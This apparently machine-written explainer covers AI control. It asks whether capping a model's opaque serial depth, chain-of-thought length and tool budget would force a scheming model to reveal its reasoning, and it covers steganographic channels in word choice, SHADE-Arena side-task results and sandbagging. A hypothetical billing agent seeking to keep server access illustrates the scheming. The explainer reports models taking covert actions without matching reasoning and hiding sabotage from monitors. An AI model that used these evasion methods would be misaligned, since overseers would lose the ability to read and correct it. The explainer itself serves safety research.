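# Limiting an Untrusted Model's Spare Capacity for Hidden Reasoning

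## What is spare capacity, and why limit it?

Spare capacity, or slack, is any resource a language model has beyond what its assigned task needs. It can be computation inside the network, room for extra messages in the text the model writes, or leftover time and actions when the model works on its own for minutes or hours. Nobody can read how the model uses some of this capacity, so a model with a plan to hide could do its planning there. One proposed safeguard is to keep the unreadable part small.

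The question became pressing in 2026. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists a series of incidents from that year, including a multiday effort by OpenAI's internal AI agents to break into computer systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers watch for such conduct partly by reading what models write as they work. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that many of the properties this oversight relies on are weakening.

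### How a language model writes and reasons

Software splits text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. A token can be a whole word, a fragment of a word or a single character. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* (2025) describes how the model converts each token into a string of numbers and sends these through a stack of layers, each of which feeds its results to the next. The model uses the output of the last layer to predict which token is likely to follow. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The system adds the new token to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. Every forward pass uses the same number of layers, so the model uses as many layers to produce a closing bracket as to produce the decisive figure in a calculation.

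Nearly all current models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens while processing the current one. To avoid repeating work, the system stores two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", for every past token at every attention layer. This store, called the KV cache, holds far more information than the visible text. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000, about the size used by the early model GPT-2, can carry at most log₂ 50,000 bits, or just under 16, while the internal state behind it consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Later tokens can use everything in the cache, but a person reading the text can't see it.

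But information moves through the cache in only one direction. When the model processes later tokens, layers 21 and above can use what layer 20 worked out about an early token, but layers 1 to 20 can't. Information gets from the top of the network back to the bottom only when the model writes a token, which enters at layer 1 on the next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of steps, each dependent on the one before, must at some point pass through the written text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the longest chain of computing steps that doesn't pass through anything readable. Parallel work avoids this bottleneck, because a transformer can run a great many computations at once as long as none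 has to wait for a long string of others.

A model's chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. The CoT serves as working memory, where the model writes down partial results and reads them back when needed.

People can usually follow a CoT because of how developers train models. In pre-training, the model learns to predict huge amounts of human text and picks up the ordinary meanings of words. Reinforcement learning then rewards outputs that score well and penalises those that score badly. In mathematics or programming, the score may depend only on whether the answer is right. Korbak and colleagues argue that because such a reward puts no direct pressure on the CoT to look acceptable, the CoT may reveal an intent to misbehave that the answer would not. But the model may also stop using words as people do, because nothing in the reward requires it to.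 Some experimental models use latent reasoning, in which the model feeds an internal state back into its own layers in place of a token, so it can take many reasoning steps without putting them into words. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) treats such states as unreadable, in contrast to tokens whose meanings come from pre-training.

Models now often work as agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this word for systems that pursue goals using tools, such as memory, a web browser or a computer interface. The code that connects the model to its tools is called scaffolding. An agent reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again, perhaps hundreds of times in one job. It leaves behind its text and a log of its tool calls.

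### Scheming, and the people and models that watch for it

Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that a model's overseers would reject. The report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examined one form of it, in which an AI fakes good behaviour during training to gain power. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) uses a broader definition, "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", which also covers a model that acquires such a goal after training, from something it encounters in use. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) describes scheming by its outward behaviour, in which the model complies under oversight and pursues its own goals when unobserved. On any of these accounts, a schemer has to do some reasoning that it has an incentive to hide.

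A model is untrusted if its overseers cannot rule out that it is scheming, so even a harmless model can be untrusted. To catch misbehaviour, developers use a monitor, which is a person or another model that reads the model's reasoning and actions. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one frontier agent reviewing another as typical. Software can then block a suspicious action, or a person can investigate it.

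How well monitoring works depends as much on the monitored model as on the monitor. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well overseers can use a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The CoT is especially valuable evidence because it can show a plan before the model acts on it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as they become more intelligent.

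### Three kinds of spare capacity

Suppose a company gives an agent the job of fixing a bug in its billing program that sometimes charges a customer twice. The agent can read the code, run tests, edit files and write a note to the engineer who will approve the change. Suppose it also has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to keep its access to the company's servers after the job ends. It would have to work out whether this repair gives it a chance to keep that access and whether the engineer would notice. It could do this reasoning in three places.

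**Computation inside forward passes.** Much of what the agent writes takes little thought, such as file names, brackets and the ends of predictable phrases. Each of those tokens still goes through every layer of the network. The computation a token doesn't need is spare, and the network could use it to work on the second goal and store the results in the KV cache for later tokens. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy on the forum LessWrong, calls this hidden parallelized reasoning, because the important steps run in parallel inside the network and never appear in the CoT. The monitor would see only the reasoning about double charges.

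An agent could hide a message in its choice of words. Where two words would serve equally well, the choice between them can carry one bit, and a choice among *k* equally good options can carry log₂ *k* bits. If the agent's debugging notes contain 200 free choices between two words, they have room for 200 bits, or 25 characters at eight bits each. That is enough for a short verdict on the second goal but far too little for a long argument. Because the agent rereads its notes as it works, it could in principle store a conclusion there and retrieve it later.

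Steganography is hiding a message in innocent-looking content so that its presence goes unnoticed. Encoded reasoning is the more general term for a CoT whose useful content is in a code that a reader does not see. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) focuses on the effect of hidden content, which is to give those who can decode it usable information that others lack. In its example, which is close to the billing job, a reasoning trace carries encoded hints for passing difficult unit tests, which are small automatic checks on a program. An agent that can decode the hints passes at a much higher rate than one that cannot. That difference in pass rates could reveal the code even when the text looks flawless.

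**Time and tool calls.** The company might allow the agent 100 tool calls and an hour, when the repair takes only 12 calls and ten minutes. The agent could use the remaining 88 calls and 50 minutes to find out who approves changes and how closely that person reads them. It could also do this while waiting for a long test run. These calls are logged, but they look ordinary because careful repair work can also involve a thorough search through the company's files.

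Spare capacity poses a different problem for the monitor in each place, and the remedies differ too. The monitor never sees the surplus computation, but a developer can restrict it by building a network with less opaque serial depth. The monitor sees the whole coded message but does not recognise it as coded, and the developer can disrupt the code by having another model reword the text. The monitor can see and understand the extra tool calls if it has time to read them and a reason to suspect them, and the developer can reduce their number with a tighter budget.

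### Capacity, use and purpose

None of this shows that the agent does any hidden reasoning. An agent can have the capacity to reason unseen without using it, and can use it without a harmful purpose. People often conflate capacity, use and purpose when they argue about hidden reasoning.

Spare capacity may be of little use by itself. Two hundred free word choices do not help a model that cannot work out its verdict and encode it in sensible debugging notes at the same time. Using spare capacity also does not imply bad intent. The billing agent might check, entirely inside its forward passes, that the repair will not break a neighbouring part of the program, and never write this down. This hidden reasoning is exactly what the company wants the agent to do.

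A model can develop even a private code without any harmful purpose. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical system that receives information correlated with the right answer, but only at the first step of its reasoning. If the system can pass this information along in code, its later steps are more likely to guess correctly, so training that rewards correct answers will tend to favour the code. This is still a concern for overseers, because a model with a harmful purpose could use the same code.

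An agent can also act on a purpose without concealed reasoning. An agent trying to keep its access might write out its plan in plain English, or leave a vulnerability in a repair with very little reasoning.

Capacity, use and purpose each require different evidence. For capacity, researchers can calculate an upper bound on a network's opaque serial depth from its design, without running it. To show use, they have to intervene, for instance by rewording a CoT and checking whether the model then does worse. Purpose is the hardest to establish because, according to Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, a policy that depends on oversight may be indistinguishable during training from one that is sincerely aligned. Limits on spare capacity are attractive because they don't require overseers to determine the model's purpose. But they restrict an honest agent as much as a scheming one, so they may prevent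 useful checks on the neighbouring code as well as plotting.

### The proposal and the main worry

A scheming model with little capacity for hidden reasoning must either write its reasoning where a monitor can read it or do without that reasoning. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might reason in the open. It may be unable to do the task any other way, or it may merely tend to think out loud. That tendency can fade, especially in a model that has learned that someone reads its chain of thought. Limiting spare capacity is meant to make more kinds of scheming impossible without visible reasoning, so that monitoring them does not depend on the model's goodwill.

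A developer might make this the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a version in which evaluations must establish that models "cannot cause catastrophes through single forward passes alone".

Limiting spare capacity prevents covert scheming only if the scheming takes more reasoning than the remaining capacity can hold, so how strict the limit must be depends on the scheme. Deciding to leave one weak check in a billing program might take very little reasoning. Assigning a task that forces the model to write out reasoning is also not enough. As Korbak and colleagues point out, the CoT for a hard task may contain only benign-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays hidden.

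The proposal also needs a monitor that interprets the CoT correctly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways for CoT monitoring to fail: the CoT omits the information, the CoT contains it in a form that others cannot easily understand, or the CoT states it clearly but the monitor still makes the wrong prediction. Limiting spare capacity targets the first failure, and rewording the CoT may help with some cases of the second. Neither helps when the monitor misjudges a clear statement.

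The main worry is that limiting hidden reasoning in one place moves it to another. Suppose the company shortens the billing agent's notes to leave less room for codes. The agent still has to fix the bug, so training under the shorter limit would reward doing more of the work in its forward passes. Korbak and colleagues raise this possibility when they suggest that penalties on CoT length might cause a model to shortcut important reasoning steps. If the company instead chooses a network with fewer layers, the agent has to write more, and longer notes have more room for codes. A cap on tool calls could lead the agent to plan more before each call. A drop in hidden reasoning in the notes, the forward passes or the tool calls is therefore weak evidence of safety until someone has measured the other two under the same limit.

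## Does covert scheming need spare capacity?

The case for limiting spare capacity can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scheming takes reasoning that the assigned task does not.
2. That reasoning is too long to fit in the room that overseers cannot read.
3. Developers can cap that room.
4. So a schemer under the cap must either reveal some of its reasoning or fail.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the reasoning happens while the cap is in force. If training has already built the scheme into the model's weights, or someone else has supplied the plan, the model may have very little left to work out.

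### The extra reasoning a schemer has to do

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith divides the extra reasoning into three parts. First, the model has to decide to "training-game", or do well in training as a way to gain power later. Second, it has to keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over, while people set traps that look like such opportunities. Third, it may start undermining its overseers early, for instance by putting backdoors into code, in which case it has to carry out the sabotage without being caught.

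Carlsmith expects these tasks to differ considerably in difficulty. Noticing that good behaviour pays off later is probably easy. Checking for a real opportunity is harder, like deciding whether to steal in a surveillance state where the police keep trying to tempt you and control much of what you see. Early undermining is harder still, because a saboteur on the Manhattan Project could not act just like a loyal employee, whereas a spy who only pretended to be loyal could. Deception also generally takes more effort than honesty, because a liar has to invent a consistent story while an honest person can simply remember what happened.

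The billing agent can want to keep its server access without much reasoning, but it needs more to find out who reviews permission changes, choose a weakness that reviewer would overlook, and prepare an innocent explanation for it.

Carlsmith uses the speed argument, which holds that training will tend to favour models that don't scheme because they can spend all their computation on the task. In a rough calculation, Carlsmith supposes that a 1,000-layer network takes at most 10,000 serial steps per input and that deciding to training-game takes ten of them, or 0.1% of the computation. A schemer may also have a simpler goal, which takes fewer parameters to store. Carlsmith estimates that this saves no more than a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%, and so thinks the extra computation probably matters more. But if training leaves a lot of slack, both differences could be too small to affect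 which model it produces.

The same numbers weaken the case for a cap. A 0.1% delay might be enough for training to select against schemers, if training is sensitive to differences that small. But a cap exposes a schemer only if its scheming needs more computation than the model can do unseen, and a ten-step decision would fit into Carlsmith's hypothetical network a thousand times over. Carlsmith also notes that a model may be able to do some of this reasoning in parallel with the task, so it might not delay the task at all.

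Those most worried about scheming tend to expect it to need little extra reasoning in absolute terms. Carlsmith suspects that they are picturing a schemer far more capable than its overseers, like an adult playing a bluffing game against children. The forum post *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives another reason to doubt that pressure for speed would prevent scheming. Models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. If such a model started each chain with a short passage of scheming, the post predicts, a mild penalty on length would not train the passage away. That would weaken the speed argument, but a monitor could still read the passage. Scheming that needs little computation would therefore defeat a cap on spare capacity only if the model could also do it without writing it down.

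### Minimal circuits

If a little slack is enough for a scheme, one might hope to remove all of it. Paul Christiano raised this possibility in his 2018 Alignment Forum post *Open question*, where he asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", a system with its own goals that solves the problem only because doing so serves them. A circuit here is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, so a smaller one does less computation.

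Christiano's intuition was that the smallest circuit could not be a daemon. Suppose the daemon uses complex reasoning to decide whether to predict well, and always decides that it should. A circuit with that answer built in would be smaller, and it could never produce a different one. This is hard to prove because the daemon's reasoning might be so scrambled together with the useful computation that no efficient procedure could find the part to remove.

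In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argued that the hope fails in general. The argument starts from tasks for which the fastest method is to learn on the spot, such as classifying a new picture after seeing a set of labelled examples. Storing every answer in advance takes more computation with each added task, while a learning algorithm needs roughly the same time for each. Hubinger supposes that the learning produces a deceptive model on one of these tasks, then combines all the tasks into one large task in which any of them can come up. The smallest circuit for the large task is the same circuit that solved the separate tasks, so it still produces the deceptive model when that one task comes up. The penalty on computation favors a fast search, but it doesn't push the search to find a fast model.

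One commenter objected that the smallest circuit would have no reason to learn anything, because a search whose result a designer could have written in directly is wasted computation, just as deception is. Hubinger replied that a table of answers won't suffice when the set of tasks is large enough, and gave the example of finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex function. Another commenter pointed out that the proof uses no special property of deception and would work for any other behaviour. The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that fast learning sometimes yields a deceptive model. Hubinger concluded that a penalty on computing time might be part of a solution but can't be all of it.

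A general-purpose language model is far from the smallest circuit that could fix a billing program, so a proof in either direction would have little direct bearing on it. Christiano drew a more useful distinction in the discussion under the original post. The intuition about smaller circuits applies only to a system that behaves well as a means to something else, because a smaller circuit could skip the step of working out that good behavior serves that end. A system that directly pursues something that happened to go along with good performance in training has no such step to skip. A commenter gave human evolution as an example, since people want tasty food and friends without first working out how these help them have descendants. Pursuing a harmful goal of that sort could take less computation than pursuing a good one.

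### Must a schemer write its reasoning down?

Whether a scheme exceeds a model's capacity for hidden reasoning depends on whether the model needs to think out loud to carry it out, or merely tends to. Korbak and colleagues call these necessity and propensity. The necessity argument holds only if models keep reasoning in natural language and the most severe harms require extended reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think the second condition is likely to hold for harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company. They leave open whether it holds for other serious harms, and expect a growing number of dangerous actions to need no reasoning as people trust AI systems with higher-stakes work. Models have often revealed their intent to misbehave by writing things like "Let's hack", but it is unclear how many of them needed to write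 out their reasoning to do so.

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes a CoT that merely rationalises an answer from one in which the model computes it. In earlier experiments, models had used hints to reach an answer without mentioning them in their CoT. To isolate the effect of necessity, Emmons and colleagues repeated such experiments but made the bad behaviour hard enough that the models needed written steps to carry it out. The models then exposed what they were doing. The researchers also tested deliberate evasion. Models could learn to obscure their intentions, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor.

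This is good evidence that a model that needs to write out its reasoning will usually write something a monitor can use. It doesn't show that real schemes are hard enough to require this, because the researchers set the difficulty themselves.

Propensity looks less dependable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AISI comparison of two successive Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of tests and Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%. Yet the rate at which the models mentioned being tested without prompting fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. This matters because recognising a test is one of the first things a schemer has to do. However, a model that recognises a test when asked afterwards may not have recognised it while doing the work.

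To get around this, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judged that it was being evaluated, and to keep any mention of this out of its reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the trained model printed the sign in 99.7% of answers when its instructions identified it as one of the models that do this. Its CoT remarked on the exam-like questions in 17.0% of cases, half the rate of the original model. On HarmBench, a safety test that looks less like an exam, it printed the sign in 5.0% of answers. The model seems to have relied on simple cues, which it didn't mention because it had been trained not to. Still, a model can evidently make this kind of judgement without writing it out, and three families of tools for reading a model's internal states failed to detect it reliably.

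OpenAI found the opposite trend in o3 and newer models, where written reasoning about the model's own situation increased during reinforcement learning. Whether a model writes down such reasoning seems to depend on how its developer trained it, which is a poor basis for a safety case.

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as agents in 400 scenarios with tools, files and a harmless assigned task. Some versions also gave the agent a conflicting long-term goal, such as ensuring that its owners keep using it. Another model judged the reasoning and the actions separately. In every version, some agents took covert actions with no matching reasoning in their chain of thought. They either left out the reason or presented the action as routine progress.

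It is unclear exactly how often this happened. When Ruan and colleagues checked the judge against human labels, it missed no scheming, and its accuracy and precision were both 83.03%. These figures are possible together only if the judge flagged every run in the sample, so the check doesn't show whether it can recognize a run without scheming. A covert action without written reasoning is also ambiguous, because the agent may have reasoned inside its forward passes or hardly reasoned at all.

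### Secret tasks with and without a chain of thought

The most direct comparison comes from SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which a prompt tells the model to complete a side task while appearing to work only on its main task. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 says the model succeeded 18% of the time when it could write out its thinking and a monitor could read it, and 16% of the time without any written thinking. Anthropic considers these rates low and argues that a model with similar ability and a real hidden goal would almost certainly get caught.

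The two rates are also very close. Written thinking may have helped the model plan and helped the monitor catch it equally. Either way, the model completed about one side task in six with no written CoT, so it did not need to write out its thinking for those tasks.

Anthropic's main claim is that Opus 4.6's unwritten reasoning is probably too weak to repeatedly work out complex sabotage plans without visible signs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage case for the model and agreed that the risk was very low. But it said several of the subclaims would remain weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

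Two months later, when Anthropic reported on a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, it had largely stopped arguing that the model was unable to do harm. Mythos Preview might manage every task in Anthropic's list of risk pathways if it had enough computation, no monitoring and repeated attempts. Anthropic now based its safety argument mostly on the model's difficulty in doing these tasks covertly and reliably.

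The April report distinguishes opaque reasoning, which is completing a task without readable reasoning about it, from secret-keeping, which is completing a task without mentioning it, even while writing at length about other things. In SHADE-Arena runs with long chains of thought, the rate of undetected success rose from about 0% in earlier models to about 3.8%, which Anthropic interprets as a modest gain in control over what the model writes. A cap on unseen computation would limit opaque reasoning, but it would not make a model worse at keeping a secret that takes little reasoning to act on.

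Still, none of the recent Claude models could reliably keep a password secret through a long conversation. Anthropic cautions that its tests put the secret in the prompt, and that a model may reveal such a secret more easily than a goal held only in its weights. By August the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

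Whether developers can limit a model's capacity for hidden reasoning depends partly on how much capability they are willing to give up. Carlsmith lists some simple measures, including time pressure, less access to computing power, and making models plan in a readable scratchpad. Taken far enough, some of these come close to using a less capable model. Models can also differ in what they can do with the same number of unseen steps. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models get better at reasoning internally, so a cap that forces one model to write out its reasoning may not force a later model to do so.

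### Schemes that need little new reasoning

The argument is weakest for schemes that leave the model almost nothing to work out when it acts. Limiting spare capacity could do more against some of these schemes than others.

Training might give the billing agent a habit of writing weak checks whenever the code controls access to a server. The agent would only need to recognise the kind of code, without planning or thinking about who is watching. METR raised a version of this objection in its October 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report. It thought Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations would not reveal, though it considered this unlikely.

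Some experimental evidence suggests that training can change behaviour around tests without any written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers trained models on invented documents about evaluation design. The models then scored as safer on safety tests but never wrote that they were being tested. The paper also reports mixed evidence on whether written awareness drives behaviour. One group found that adding or removing it made little difference in open-weight models, while another found that reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions.

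Anthropic makes a similar concession about sandbagging, or deliberately doing poor work. A model that wanted to slow down safety research could do so through many small, simple acts of incompetence. Anthropic says that where both the motive and the method are obvious from the context, the model might not reason about sandbagging at all, so a monitor would find no sign of it in the CoT. A limit on spare capacity would do little to prevent such a habit, but it might make the sandbagging harder to hide. To do serious damage, the model would have to fail often, but not so often that its results on safety research look out of line with the rest of its work. Keeping that balance on purpose takes reasoning, though a habit could also produce it by chance.

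An agent could plan once and reuse the result. Carlsmith notes that a conclusion like "do well in training" is easy to store, but that a model has to check repeatedly whether it is time to act. A stored plan also weakens Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6, because that argument concerns a model that has to keep working out its plan from scratch.

*SchemeArena* gives an idea of how much a ready-made plan can help a model scheme. When the instructions gave only a light hint about how to pursue the long-term goal, the judge found scheming in 70.85% of o1's runs and 77.04% of o4-mini's. With detailed guidance, the rates were 97.98% and 96.43%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose much less, from 63.12% to 68.68%. The detailed guidance also pushed the agents towards the goal, so the increase reflects encouragement as well as the ready-made plan.

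A limit's effect depends on where the plan is stored. If the billing agent saves it in a notes file or passes it to another copy of itself, the plan has to go through text. Anthropic relies on this. The channels its models could use to spread a complex plan, such as code and internal messages, are in plain text and monitored in some form, and it expects that someone would notice a plan that reached hundreds of copies over a few days. Smaller memories and shorter notes would make such a plan harder to store. They would do nothing about a plan stored in the weights, where an attacker could put one by planting detailed instructions in the training data. Even then, Anthropic points out, the model would have to adapt the plan to circumstances the attacker did not foresee, and a cap could make that harder.

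Memory also creates a problem for testing. A Google DeepMind safety case relies on tests meant to show that the company's models lack the situational awareness to scheme. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) finds that these tests miss awareness that a model builds gradually through stored memories or over several sessions. An agent might pass every test in a fresh session and still have enough awareness to scheme after a month of deployment.

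**A single decision at the right moment.** An agent might behave perfectly until one valuable opportunity appears, and then act on it. The decision can be very short, but judging the opportunity can take longer if the agent wants to avoid getting caught. Anthropic told Mythos Preview to be careful and attempt a side task only when confident of staying undetected. Under the most successful wording, the model attempted only one SHADE-Arena task and succeeded about 35% of the time. The same wording lowered its success rate on a second set of tasks, so Anthropic could not tell whether the model had become better at choosing.

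Anthropic also tested a strategy of acting very rarely, which would make a harmful action unlikely to show up in testing. Several Claude models could act at a target rate when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness, such as a long random identifier. In more realistic prompts without one, all of them almost never acted. The models could reason openly and at length about whether to act, which a real schemer would have to avoid.

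Suppose the billing agent finds an administrator's password in a log file. Someone might have left it there by mistake or planted it as a trap. A tight cap on hidden reasoning could make the agent worse at telling which, and so more likely to write out its doubts or fall for a trap. The cap would not stop an agent that uses the password without considering whether it is a trap.

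## How much step-by-step reasoning fits between two readable tokens?

A developer who wants to cap hidden reasoning needs to measure how much of it a model has room for. Total computation is a poor measure. A transformer does a great deal of computation for every token, but mostly in parallel, whereas planning often needs steps that build on one another.

Suppose the billing agent has to find which of 500 files mention the engineer who will review its repair. It can check them all at once, since no check depends on another. But if it has to find a team in one file, then a rota on the team's page, then the reviewer on the rota, each lookup needs the result of the one before.

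One forward pass can fit only a limited number of such dependent lookups, because each takes at least one layer. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls results in the KV cache "depth-frozen" because only higher layers can use them. The model has to write a token to start again at layer 1.

### What Li and colleagues proved

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) made this argument precise for a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. The length *n* of its input grows, and its width may grow as fast as any fixed power of *n*.

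Without a chain of thought, such a network can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. These are the problems that a fixed-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of *n*. The class doesn't even include parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

If the network may write *T* tokens before answering, where *T* grows no faster than a power of *n*, it can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve, however deep the circuit. The proof uses one token per gate. Attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs from the text so far, the rest of the network computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as the next token. The output then re-enters at the bottom of the network, which resets its depth to zero.

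Very short chains add almost no computational power. A chain of ten bits has only 1,024 possible contents, so a shallow circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. Li and colleagues showed that a chain whose length grows only as log *n*, where *n* is the input length, leaves the network inside AC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a logarithmic number of steps adds little, while a linear number adds much more.

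Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to track five objects through a series of shuffles. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five options. Models that wrote down the arrangement after each shuffle did far better, even with very few layers. Other models were trained to predict the same arrangements but couldn't write them down and read them back. They did worse than the models that wrote them down, so the extra information in training doesn't explain the whole gain.

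The theorem shows that a network of fixed depth must fail on some problems once the input is long enough, but it doesn't specify that length for a particular model. Even the shuffles need fewer sequential steps than they seem to. A network could combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing 1,024 shuffles in ten rounds. A 60-layer model might be able to do that in a single pass. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, possibly different ones for each input length, not that training would find them.

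### Opaque serial depth

To measure a particular network's depth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the network as a circuit of simple gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output. The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit, within a size limit, that computes the same function. Without that limit, any network would count as shallow, because a circuit could simply store a table of every possible input and its answer.

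The analyst then marks some points in the computation as readable. For an ordinary language model, these are the input tokens and every token the model writes. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between readable points.

Nobody knows an efficient way to find the shallowest circuit, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore start with the network as its designers wrote it. A search sets out from each readable point, adds up the depth of the operations along every path, and stops wherever it meets another readable point. The longest total is the bound. Adding up *n* numbers counts as ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ steps, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the pairs, and so on. (The brackets mean rounding up.)

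Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and applies a simple function called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero (one step). That makes 2.
- In the second hidden layer, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (one step), adds the four products (two steps) and applies a ReLU (one step). That makes 4.
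- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (one step) and adds them (two steps), which makes 3.

The bound is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling each hidden layer to eight units would double or quadruple the multiplications in each layer but add only two steps, one for each of the two sums.

The same method gives these bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum context length:

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by software |
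|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The software takes seconds where a careful hand calculation can take hours, but it misses shortcuts and overestimates the bound by about 28%. Longer inputs barely raise the bound. In the 1B model, only four layers attend to the whole context, and each doubling of the context adds eight steps.

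Most of the steps in a depth of 4,490 are additions inside the large sums that every layer computes, not separate thoughts. The layer count is probably a better guide to how many ideas could build on one another, though nobody knows how many layers one idea takes.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the software on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model's bound was 4,096, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they concluded that such models are likely to be shallower. However, the model had 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, which explains part of the gap. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order, with a bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4's 26B mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for the larger 31B model, which has no experts.

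### NLS depth and its three conditions

The weak point in this definition is the word "readable". Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the choice to the analyst, with some advice on how to make it. Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, fix the choice in advance. They call their version NLS depth, short for "Natural-Language-rooted node"-Separated depth. A point in the computation counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

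- Pre-training has taught the model to produce human-understandable material there. Code, images and the output of other models that meet the conditions all count.
- The model can output only tokens whose meanings come from that pre-training, apart from a few markers with a clear purpose, such as the one that ends a text.
- The developer has not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data, for instance as a code for its own internal states.

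These conditions also rule out training that passes error signals back through tokens as if they were internal states. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't do this, because it treats each token as a completed choice and rewards or penalises that choice.

For a standard transformer whose layers attend to the whole context, the approximate formula is

NLS depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

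where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the width (how many numbers represent each token) and *S* the length of the text in tokens. The term with *d* comes from large sums across the width, and the term with *S* from attention's sum over earlier tokens.

In a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and a length of 131,072 (2¹⁷), each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, so a full pass has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160 steps. If the model runs all its layers twice before each token, the depth is 10,320. If it instead takes 1,000 latent reasoning steps, each a full pass, the depth is 5,160,000.

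Sheffield and colleagues estimate that the depth of ordinary transformers doubles only every three to four years. At that rate, a second loop adds as much depth as three or four years of growth, and 1,000 latent steps add as much as more than thirty years of growth.

The two papers calculate depth differently, so Gemma 3 1B has a bound of 4,490 in the Google DeepMind paper and 1,954 in the Redwood paper. Redwood's gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can do a multiplication and an addition that Google DeepMind counts as separate steps. Redwood's calculation also runs some operations in parallel that Google DeepMind counts one after another. A developer could more than halve a model's reported depth by switching methods, so Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, using the same method for both.

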